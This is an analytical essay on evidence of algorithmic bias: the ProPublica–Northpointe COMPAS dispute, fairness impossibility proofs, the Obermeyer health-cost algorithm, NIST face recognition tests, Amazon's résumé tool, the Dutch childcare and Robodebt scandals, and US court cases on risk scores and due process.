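ProPublica's basic finding had a precedent. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army used the same kind of table to study another risk score among 532 men in a work-release programme. The score wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7% of white men. Yet when ProPublica's reporters asked Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 risk tools, about studies of racial bias in the United States, she could find no substantial set of them. "The data do not exist," she said. ProPublica applied Whiteacre's method to a sample more than ten times as large as his, and its article opened with a story about two teenagers and a bicycle.

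### The people in the story

In 2014 Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 in total, in a Fort Lauderdale suburb. They tried to ride them but dropped them when a woman gave chase. The summer before, Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man, had stolen $86.35 worth of tools from a shop. Prater had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, while Borden had a record of juvenile misdemeanours. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

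Angwin and colleagues paired other defendants in the same way. Bernard Parker, who is Black and had once resisted arrest without violence, scored 10 and did not reoffend. Dylan Fugett, who is white and had a prior attempted burglary, scored 3, and police later arrested him three times on drug charges.

Such pairs make a false positive easy to understand, but the evidence of a racial disparity is in the error rates. The pairs are poor evidence of a pattern because the reporters could choose from thousands of people. Their table includes 349 white defendants whom COMPAS flagged and who did not reoffend, and 532 Black defendants whom it rated low and who reoffended, so a reporter who wanted to argue the opposite could have found equally striking pairs.

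It is also hard to establish how the score affected Borden. Judge John Hurley raised the bond for her and her friend, Sade Jones, from the recommended $0 to $1,000 each, and they spent two nights in jail. Hurley did not remember the case and could not tell the reporters whether the scores had influenced him. He also said he hadn't relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. Across the county, people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but the reporters acknowledged that these people might also have been poorer and less able to pay bond.

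The clearest evidence that a score had changed someone's punishment came from Wisconsin. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. Judge James Babler looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Brennan later testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing, and Babler cut the term to 18 months. Babler said he would probably have given that sentence in the first place without the scores, which suggests they had added about six months.

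Zilly's case does not show racial bias, and Broward County did not use the scores in sentencing. *Machine Bias* therefore combined a racial disparity in Florida with harm to one person in Wisconsin, where the state's Supreme Court was already considering a challenge to the use of COMPAS by another defendant, Eric Loomis. The article established that the disparity occurred and that a score could lengthen a sentence, but it did not measure how much extra time Black defendants spent in jail because of COMPAS.

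### Northpointe's rebuttal

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias. The company had analysed the same data but grouped defendants by their rating rather than by whether they later reoffended. Of the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, 1,369 reoffended, or 63%. Of the 854 white defendants with that rating, 505 reoffended, or 59%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, or PPV. Northpointe argued that because the two figures were close, the rating meant much the same thing for both races.

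Northpointe defended this measure on practical grounds, arguing that a judge at a hearing can see the defendant's rating but can't know whether the defendant will reoffend, and so can't use an error rate that depends on knowing this. The company described the gap in false positives as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

In September 2016, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reached a similar conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They calculated reoffending rates for each of Northpointe's risk categories. They found that 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants reoffended in the low category, 53% and 56% in the medium category, and 73% and 75% in the high category. They applied professional standards for psychological and educational tests, under which bias depends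 on whether a score predicts the outcome differently for different groups. A gap in average scores is not evidence of bias under those standards.

They also objected that the reporters had treated one racial difference in the score's predictive power as real, although it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in a sample of more than 10,000 people. They added that Northpointe had developed the scales for people on probation and other supervision, whereas the reporters had tested them on defendants awaiting trial. This second objection applies at least as much to Broward County, which was using the scores on those defendants.

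Flores and colleagues did not endorse COMPAS or the use of risk scores in sentencing. They worried that lawmakers would abandon risk assessment and go back to unaided human judgement, which decades of research had found less accurate. ProPublica's data could not show whether COMPAS was more accurate than unaided judges, because the reporters had only compared how it treated two groups.

ProPublica replied in July 2016 and stood by its conclusions. The reporters agreed that police arrested a larger share of Black defendants for new crimes, but said this did not fully explain the difference in risk scores. COMPAS had rated 59% of Black defendants as higher risk, and 51% reoffended. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. In a companion technical response, ProPublica addressed the complaint that combining the medium and high categories had inflated the false positives. When the reporters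 counted only the high category, the racial gap widened, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely to be in it as white defendants who did not reoffend.

The replies also contained mistakes. ProPublica wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of its higher-risk Black defendants and 23% of comparable white defendants. Those figures are actually the shares of defendants who did not reoffend but had been rated higher-risk. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend. In the technical response, ProPublica claimed that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, but its own table shows the opposite. The reporters had correctly calculated that the odds of reoffending increased by a larger factor between lower and higher scores for white defendants, but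 Black defendants had higher odds at both levels.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a score could be fair by one standard and unfair by another. He said that "from the perspective of the sentencer it might be unbiased," but that a defendant could reasonably see bias.

### Why the measures conflict

Both sides had calculated their main figures from the same table. The figures are tied together by an equation in which p is the base rate, meaning how common reoffending is in a group, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate:

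FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

The equation follows from counting people. The system correctly flags a share of those who reoffend equal to 1−FNR, and each correct flag comes with (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If 60% of flagged people reoffend, for example, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones. Multiplying 1−FNR by (1−PPV)/PPV gives the number of wrong flags per person who reoffends. Multiplying that by p/(1−p), the number of people who reoffend for each person who does not, gives the number of wrong flags per person who does not reoffend, which is the false positive rate.

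| Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| p/(1−p) | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| (1−PPV)/PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 1−FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

If COMPAS had had the same PPV (61%) and false negative rate (37%) for both groups as it had for the whole sample, the false positive rates would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because the base rates differed. By this calculation, about three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica reported would have remained.

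If both error rates had instead been the same for Black and white defendants, again at the values for the whole sample, 67% of flagged Black defendants would have reoffended, but only 56% of flagged white defendants. The disparity ProPublica reported would have disappeared, but white defendants could have complained that the higher-risk label was correct less often for them.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) proved that this is a general problem. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect risk score with the same PPV in both groups cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both.

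Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Among people who receive a risk score of, say, 30%, about 30% in each group should reoffend.
- People who reoffend should have the same average score in each group.
- People who do not reoffend should have the same average score in each group.

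No scoring method can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The result applies however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimated probabilities by hand would face the same limit.

These proofs explain how ProPublica's and Northpointe's calculations could both be correct. They don't show that COMPAS's error rates were as low or as similar between races as they could have been. A more accurate tool could have wrongly flagged fewer people of both races, and a county can change the error rates by choosing a different cut-off.

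The proofs also take the base rates as given, and in Broward County these came from arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates reflects policing. A higher-risk label would then look more accurate for Black defendants than it was. A 2013 study that ProPublica cited, on another risk score, suggested that bias in the justice system might distort measurements of true reoffending in this way. Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe had a record of crimes that led to no arrest.

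### An error in the public data

ProPublica published its data and code, so others could check its work and use the records in their own research. Three years passed before anyone reported an important mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the date the county assessed each defendant. The reporters had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so they could follow a person for two full years only if the assessment was by 1 April 2014. They had applied that limit to people who did not reoffend but not to people who did, so the two-year data included 998 extra people, all of whom had reoffended.

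Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effect on the other figures varies.

| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

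Correcting the mistake can't change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the mistake involved none of them. The false negative rates hardly change, because COMPAS had rated the extra reoffenders much like the others. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds, but the share of flagged defendants who reoffended is 52%, not the 61% it reported. The mistake had made COMPAS look better on this measure, which Northpointe preferred. The base rates still differ by about 12 or 13 percentage points, so the mathematical conflict remains.

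Barenstein points out that neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the problem when they analysed the data. By 2019 the dataset was perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness, and most researchers had used it as provided. This is a drawback of relying on one newsroom's files, though nobody outside ProPublica could have found the error if the files had stayed private.

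The release also helped with a question that Judge Hurley could not answer, which was whether COMPAS affected judges' decisions. The economist Bo Cowgill used the data to study defendants near the boundaries between COMPAS categories. A person who scores 4 is probably much like a person who scores 5, but COMPAS labels the first low and the second medium, so a jump in detention at the boundary is evidence that the label affected the judge. According to Barenstein, Cowgill found a noticeable effect, though it's unclear whether he had corrected the data.

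### From whether bias existed to how to measure it

In January 2016 Daniel Castro said that the FTC could only speculate about how big data might harm consumers. Northpointe could not dismiss *Machine Bias* as speculation, because its software had rated real people and anyone could count the errors. The company accepted that the false positive rates differed but argued that the difference was not bias. Flores and colleagues also disputed ProPublica's finding of bias by proposing a different test for it.

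Researchers soon took up the dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues cited both ProPublica's article and Northpointe's rebuttal. In October 2016, Sam Corbett-Davies, Emma Pierson, Avi Feller and Sharad Goel argued in the Washington Post that it was "not that clear" whether COMPAS was biased. Barenstein credits the dispute with prompting intense debate and research on how to define fairness.

The field predates ProPublica's investigation. Computer scientists had published methods for removing discrimination from classifiers by 2010, and Barocas and Selbst's paper was already circulating. The reporters added a real case in which reasonable definitions of fairness gave opposite answers, along with public data for testing new definitions. Their finding was influential partly because it was contestable. If COMPAS had failed every measure of fairness, the scandal would have been simpler, but it would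 have left mathematicians with less to prove.

The record suggests that a contested finding moved the debate, at least among researchers, but it is weaker evidence of an effect on courts and legislatures. Flores and colleagues feared that the article was already affecting policy, and quoted a federal defender who doubted that anyone could build a risk tool without "similar racial biases". But one quotation does not show that policy changed. The new debate also gave companies a way to defend themselves, because when definitions of fairness conflict, a vendor can report the one on which its product does well.

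### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare score

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, 2025) describes a government's attempt to choose a definition of fairness in advance. It was a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam had built Smart Check to select welfare applications for closer investigation. Officials knew about earlier Dutch scandals over discriminatory fraud detection, and they gave the reporters extensive access to the project.

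Amsterdam left nationality and gender out of the model. In early tests, it still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers adjusted the weight of cases in the training data to spread wrongful investigations more evenly, and the gap shrank. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women more often than men. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

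ProPublica had to request records and match thousands of arrest files to find a disparity that no official had looked for. In Amsterdam, officials measured the disparity in their own system and stopped before using the system across the city. The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits, had opposed the project before the trial began. Its objections went beyond error rates, and some members thought the city should not be scoring welfare applicants for suspicion at all.

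## Evidence from internal data, official tests and public inquiries

Amsterdam's officials could see what information their welfare model used, whom it flagged and whether an investigation then found anything wrong. Outsiders can rarely see all three. Latanya Sweeney, for example, found a gap in arrest advertisements, and the companies' records might have shown her what caused it. Internal records also help measure the size of a harm, because they cover the real people a system has processed, whereas an audit usually covers invented applicants or a small sample.

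### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools.

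They worked with a large academic hospital that used the software, and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. The hospital's records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. For each patient, the researchers had the risk score, the insurance claims behind it, and the diagnoses, laboratory results and costs that followed. They also knew what the software had been built to predict. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

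The software did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues tested it for bias by comparing Black and white patients with the same score, who should have been about equally ill if the score measured need equally well in both groups. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

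The reason was that the developers had trained the software to predict the next year's medical costs, because insurance data contain no measure of future health needs. It predicted costs well for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Northpointe had defended COMPAS by arguing that a rating meant much the same thing for both races, and this software would have passed the same test on costs.

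But American health care spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on other patients with the same number of chronic conditions. As a result, the more accurately the software predicted costs, the more it underestimated Black patients' needs. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage does not explain the difference in spending. The researchers suggested that poverty made it harder to get to a doctor, and that distrust and discrimination also reduced the care Black patients received.

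The researchers had access to the data, so they could test this explanation. They trained three new models on the same patients, with the same inputs and method, and changed only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
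|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from costs to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. Barocas and Selbst had warned that an employer's definition of a "good employee" could disadvantage a protected group. Here the choice of target had similarly disadvantaged Black patients, and the researchers could measure its effect while holding the rest of the model constant.

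They also estimated how many Black patients the original software had left out. In a simulation, they compared the white patient just above the threshold for automatic selection with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the threshold were equally ill, which raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The retrained model's 26.7% is a more realistic guide to what better software would achieve, because the simulation used the patients' actual health in the year concerned, information no model would have in advance.

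The software came from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth replied, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, that the score was only one of many things meant to guide selection, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The hospital's records made it possible to check whether doctors had corrected the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If it had selected the patients with the worst predicted health, the figure would have been 29.2%.

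An industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, told Fierce Healthcare that the study covered only one medical centre, and asked whether the problem was the tool or how the centre had used it. The manufacturer had already partly answered that question. After the researchers contacted the company, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers suggested a target that combined health with costs, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They then began working unpaid with the manufacturer on a version for general use.

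The study is stronger on attribution than anything an outside tester had produced, but it does not show how many patients became sicker or died because they missed a place. The researchers could not publish the patients' records, so they released their code with artificial data. Outsiders therefore can't check the original records as Barenstein did with ProPublica's, although the manufacturer's replication makes a serious error less likely. The fix did not reach every product. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms he and his colleagues had studied were still in use.

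### The US government's test of face recognition

Official bodies can test many companies' products on data that private researchers can't obtain. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, did this for face recognition. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported results for 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers. The tests used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, from police mugshots, visa files, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings.

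Grother and colleagues noted that people often cited tests of gender labelling, such as *Gender Shades*, as evidence against face recognition. Face recognition is a different task, which compares photographs to establish who someone is. It can make two kinds of mistake. In a false positive, it matches photographs of two different people, which can let an impostor through a security check or bring suspicion on an innocent person. In a false negative, it fails to match two photographs of the same person, who can usually try again if this happens at a border gate or on a phone.

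False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. In the good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, they were most common for American Indians. Most algorithms also produced two to five times as many false positives for women as for men.

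The results varied greatly between vendors. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training photographs matter, though NIST did not investigate causes. Some developers, including Idemia and NEC, supplied database-search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. NIST declined to average its results across algorithms, comparing this to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. Most organisations use one algorithm, so they need to know how that one performs.

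Both sides of the argument over bias could therefore cite the same test. MIT Technology Review reported that a majority of the industry's algorithms did worse on nonwhite faces. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the parent organisation of the Center for Data Innovation, responded with *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), by Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro. Castro had helped to compile the 2014 catalogue of "speculative" harms. This time he had government data, and he and McLaughlin argued mostly about how high the error rates were. At one setting, for example, an algorithm from the company Camvi falsely matched American Indian women 13 times as often as white men, but still only slightly more than once in 10,000 comparisons. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, similarly pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had false match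 rates above 1% for any group.

Castro and McLaughlin were right that a large ratio can describe a rare mistake, but how much a rare mistake matters depends partly on how many comparisons the software makes. If a system compared a suspect's photograph with 1.8 million mugshots, the number in San Diego's database, and wrongly matched one in 10,000, a single search would produce 180 false matches. Real systems can use stricter settings, so this isn't an estimate of how they perform, but it shows why an error rate that seems negligible at a border gate may be serious in a police search.

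ITIF estimated that the 25,102 searches law enforcement ran in San Diego in 2018 would have produced 13 false positives. It assumed that the police used one of the best algorithms, that half the people they searched for were not in the database, and that one in 1,000 searches for those people would return a false match. It also assumed photographs as good as NIST's, which police may not have. Privacy SOS, a site critical of the technology, called NIST's results a best case because surveillance footage is often much worse than those photographs. It added that Amazon had not submitted its product, Rekognition, for testing.

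San Diego's police had not tracked how well their searches worked, so nobody could compare the estimate with actual mistakes. Some police systems return a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, whether or not the right person is among them. A human then chooses from the list, and NIST did not test how well humans do this. NIST had measured the error rates of face recognition far more thoroughly than any previous test described here, but counting wrongful arrests required records that police departments either held or had never made.

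### What insiders said about Amazon's recruiting tool

A company's employees can reveal a system that outsiders don't know exists. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters on software that Amazon began building in 2014 to review job applicants' résumés. His sources were five unnamed people familiar with the project.

They described a team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh who built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Some of the people said that the tool gave candidates between one and five stars. By 2015, Amazon had realised that it was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured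 verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

Barocas and Selbst had warned that software trained on an employer's past decisions could reproduce the prejudice in them. The insiders' account is close to that warning, and it gives more detail about how the bias arose than a résumé test could have. But Dastin published no test results, and his article does not give the size of the penalty or the number of women it affected.

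It's also unclear whether the tool kept anyone from getting a job. The insiders said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, and bias may not have been the main reason, since the insiders said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and returned results "almost at random". The article is good evidence that a biased tool existed and fair evidence of how it worked, but it doesn't identify any applicant who was harmed.

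### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Public inquiries can demand documents and question officials under oath. In the Netherlands, parliament used these powers after the tax office wrongly accused parents of fraud and ordered them to repay their childcare allowance. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that 10,000 or more people were labelled as fraudsters, while its *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports tens of thousands of wrongly accused parents. Some lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. That number doesn't show how many of the children would have stayed with their parents if the tax office had acted properly.

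The scandal is well known for algorithmic discrimination, which was one part of it. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes a model that learned from correct and incorrect applications and selected suspicious ones for manual checks. One of its several dozen indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection agency found in 2020 that this use of citizenship was improper and discriminatory, and that it had gone on from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

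However, the size of the repayment demands came from rules that officials applied whether or not the model had selected a parent. Suppose a parent received €10,000 in allowance over a year but failed to pay €200 of the family's own share of the childcare costs. Under what the inquiry called the "all or nothing" approach, the tax office could set the allowance to zero and demand the full €10,000. If it suspected malice or gross negligence, it refused a personal repayment plan, and the parent had to pay in 24 monthly instalments of about €417. Parents who couldn't pay risked losing their car or home.

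Lawmakers considered a hardship clause, which would have allowed exceptions in extreme cases, but left it out when the system began in 2005. The government reasoned, in effect, that the benefits office should "operate like a machine" because it had so many payments to make.

Officials also chose to act against whole groups. When they suspected fraud at a childcare agency, they stopped the allowance of all the parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of them individually. They had a financial reason to be strict. From 2013 the tax office received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by reducing incorrect benefit payments. The courts upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019.

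The Dutch House of Representatives concluded that basic principles of the rule of law had been breached, and blamed legislators and the courts as well as the tax office. Blacklists and risk profiles based on nationality were outside the committee's remit, so its findings don't show how many parents came under suspicion because of their nationality. A model that ignored nationality would have spread suspicion differently, but a parent with a minor error in their paperwork could still have owed a year's allowance. A second inquiry into how this could have happened found that digitisation and budget cuts had left people with less help filling out forms while the penalties for mistakes became harsher, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

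### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual earnings evenly over the year and requires no learning algorithm. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight all year. If they had correctly claimed benefits while out of work, they would wrongly appear to have been overpaid.

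According to the trade publication Mortgage Business, the scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. That is about $4,000 each on average. The government set up a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that the commission held 46 days of hearings, heard 115 witnesses and received over 1,000 submissions.

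Commissioner Catherine Holmes found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". She criticised officials for giving so little thought to its effect on welfare recipients, and public servants for going so far to please ministers who wanted savings. According to Mamamia, an Australian news site, she was dismayed by the "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. In a sealed chapter of its report, the commission referred several people for civil or criminal proceedings.

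These findings, about an unlawful rule and the conduct of the officials who kept it going, do not depend on a comparison between races or sexes. Income averaging produced systematic errors for people with irregular earnings, so it fits a broad definition of algorithmic bias, but it would have been unlawful even if its errors had fallen equally on every protected group. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence that automated decisions can harm people on a large scale, but much weaker evidence for the discrimination that critics in the mid-2010s mostly warned about.

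### When the records arrived

In both countries, officials had warnings long before the inquiries. Dutch civil servants reported in August 2013 that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who did not know they had broken a rule. Parents wrote to the responsible minister that December. In 2017 the national ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, published a report on 232 families, but the next state secretary in charge of the tax office regarded theirs as an isolated case until 2019. SBS's *'Crude and cruel'* reports that, according to Australia's royal commission, the government should have scrapped or drastically changed Robodebt in 2017, when its "probable illegality" became clear. The scheme ran for about two more years, and the commission published its findings in July 2023.

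Legislatures and governments rarely order an inquiry of this kind until many victims are visible, so the fullest records tend to come late. Earlier evidence is usually narrower. NIST can test a prototype before anyone uses it, but can then report only error rates, because there are no victims to count. Obermeyer and colleagues could study a system while it was running because a hospital cooperated, but the decisions they examined were already several years old.

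An inquiry also can't recover records that officials never kept properly. The Dutch committee complained that ministries gave it information slowly and sometimes incompletely, and that their systems for managing information were substandard. When the government later began compensating parents, officials assumed that their records of letters sent to parents were incomplete, so they decided to believe parents who said they had not received one. NL Times (2026) reported on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that about 20,000 parents may have received compensation as victims without being entitled to it. The ministry replied that it could not tell how many without reassessing every file.

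## Lawsuits

A lawsuit can obtain a company's internal records sooner than a public inquiry can, because one person with a grievance can start it. Unlike researchers and reporters, that person can ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents, and can question its staff under oath. But courts require more evidence at each stage, and few cases reach a decision.

### From complaint to judgment

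A plaintiff must first have standing, which means a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The complaint must then state facts that would make the claim plausible if true. At this stage, called pleading, the judge does not decide whether the facts are true.

A case that survives moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents, data and testimony. Experts analyse this evidence, and the judge can exclude an expert whose method is unreliable. If a civil case goes to trial, the plaintiff usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

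Most cases end earlier, in a settlement. A settlement can pay victims and change how a company behaves, but the defendant usually admits nothing, and much of the evidence may stay confidential. A lawsuit can therefore lead a company to fix a system without any public finding about what was wrong with it.

### Courts also ask for concrete harm

The complaint that a harm is hypothetical also comes up in federal court. The credit agency TransUnion sold software that compared consumers' names with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software checked only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. In 2011 a Nissan dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report said he might be on the list, and his wife bought it instead. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, and a jury awarded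 them more than $60 million.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that 1,853 of these people had standing because TransUnion had sent reports on them to businesses during the seven months covered by the case. A false report to a third party resembles defamation, which courts have long treated as an injury. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files but no proof that TransUnion had sent it to anyone during that period, so they lacked standing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their alerts to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer.

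The 6,332 also argued that they had faced a risk of future harm. Kavanaugh replied that people who face an imminent and substantial risk can ask a court for an injunction, an order to prevent the harm, but that the risk alone does not entitle them to damages. To get damages, they would need to show that the harm occurred or that the risk itself injured them, for example by causing distress. The 6,332 had not shown that they even knew about the alerts.

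Four of the nine justices dissented. Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was so speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. TransUnion had sent out reports on 23% of the class in seven months, which supports her point. State courts can set their own rules on standing, but in federal court a false score that nobody has used will rarely support a claim for money.

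### Due process and scores that people could not check

The US Constitution requires the government to follow a fair procedure, known as due process, before it takes away someone's liberty or property. People can therefore challenge the government's use of an algorithm without proving that it is biased, or even that it made a mistake in their case.

Eric Loomis's challenge to COMPAS was pending when ProPublica published its investigation. Police in Wisconsin had linked him to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated his risk as high on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret.

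In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in July 2016 against Loomis, who had challenged the use of a COMPAS risk score in his sentencing. The court reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without it. But the court ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores to include a written warning that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether they disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The court cited ProPublica's findings, published less than two months earlier, and Northpointe's reply. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

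Teachers in Houston had more success with their lawsuit. Their school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores, and it could dismiss teachers with low ratings. SAS kept its equations and source code secret. The teachers' expert testified that nobody outside the company could verify a rating without the equations and code, and the district did not rebut this. The district also acknowledged that it would not promptly correct a teacher's rating, because that meant rerunning the whole analysis and could change other teachers' results.

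In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected most of the teachers' claims but let the due process claim go to trial. The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on ratings they could not independently verify, and paid $237,000 in legal fees. No court decided whether the ratings were accurate.

In Idaho, a formula set the care budgets of about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Some budgets fell sharply, and state officials at first refused to explain why, again citing trade secrets. The plaintiffs in *K.W. v. Armstrong* obtained the formula through the courts. According to their lawyer, Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, the state had built it from historical records but thrown out about two-thirds of them because of errors. In 2016 a federal judge ruled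 that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, and a settlement the following year required the state to replace it. In 2018 Colin Lecher reported for the Verge on a similar dispute in Arkansas, where court proceedings revealed that software used to set home-care hours had ignored problems caused by diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy.

The cases ended differently partly because the systems played different roles in the decisions. Loomis's judge said that the score had made no difference to the sentence, whereas the Idaho formula set the budgets. The cases exposed faults in the systems, but a due process claim would not have worked against a private landlord or employer, because due process restrains only the government.

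### The steps of a disparate impact claim

Discrimination law covers private companies too, but usually requires more evidence. Under Title VII, an employment disparate impact case has three steps, and the burden of proof shifts between the two sides.

First, the plaintiff has to identify a particular practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. Suppose screening software selects 500 of 5,000 women and 600 of 5,000 men for interviews. The women's rate is 83% of the men's, so the software passes the four-fifths rule. But if sex made no difference, about 550 of the 1,100 successful applicants would be women. The shortfall of 50 is about 3.2 times the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of women selected would typically vary by chance. Courts often treat a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as evidence that it isn't due to chance, so with this many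 applicants the plaintiff could still have a case.

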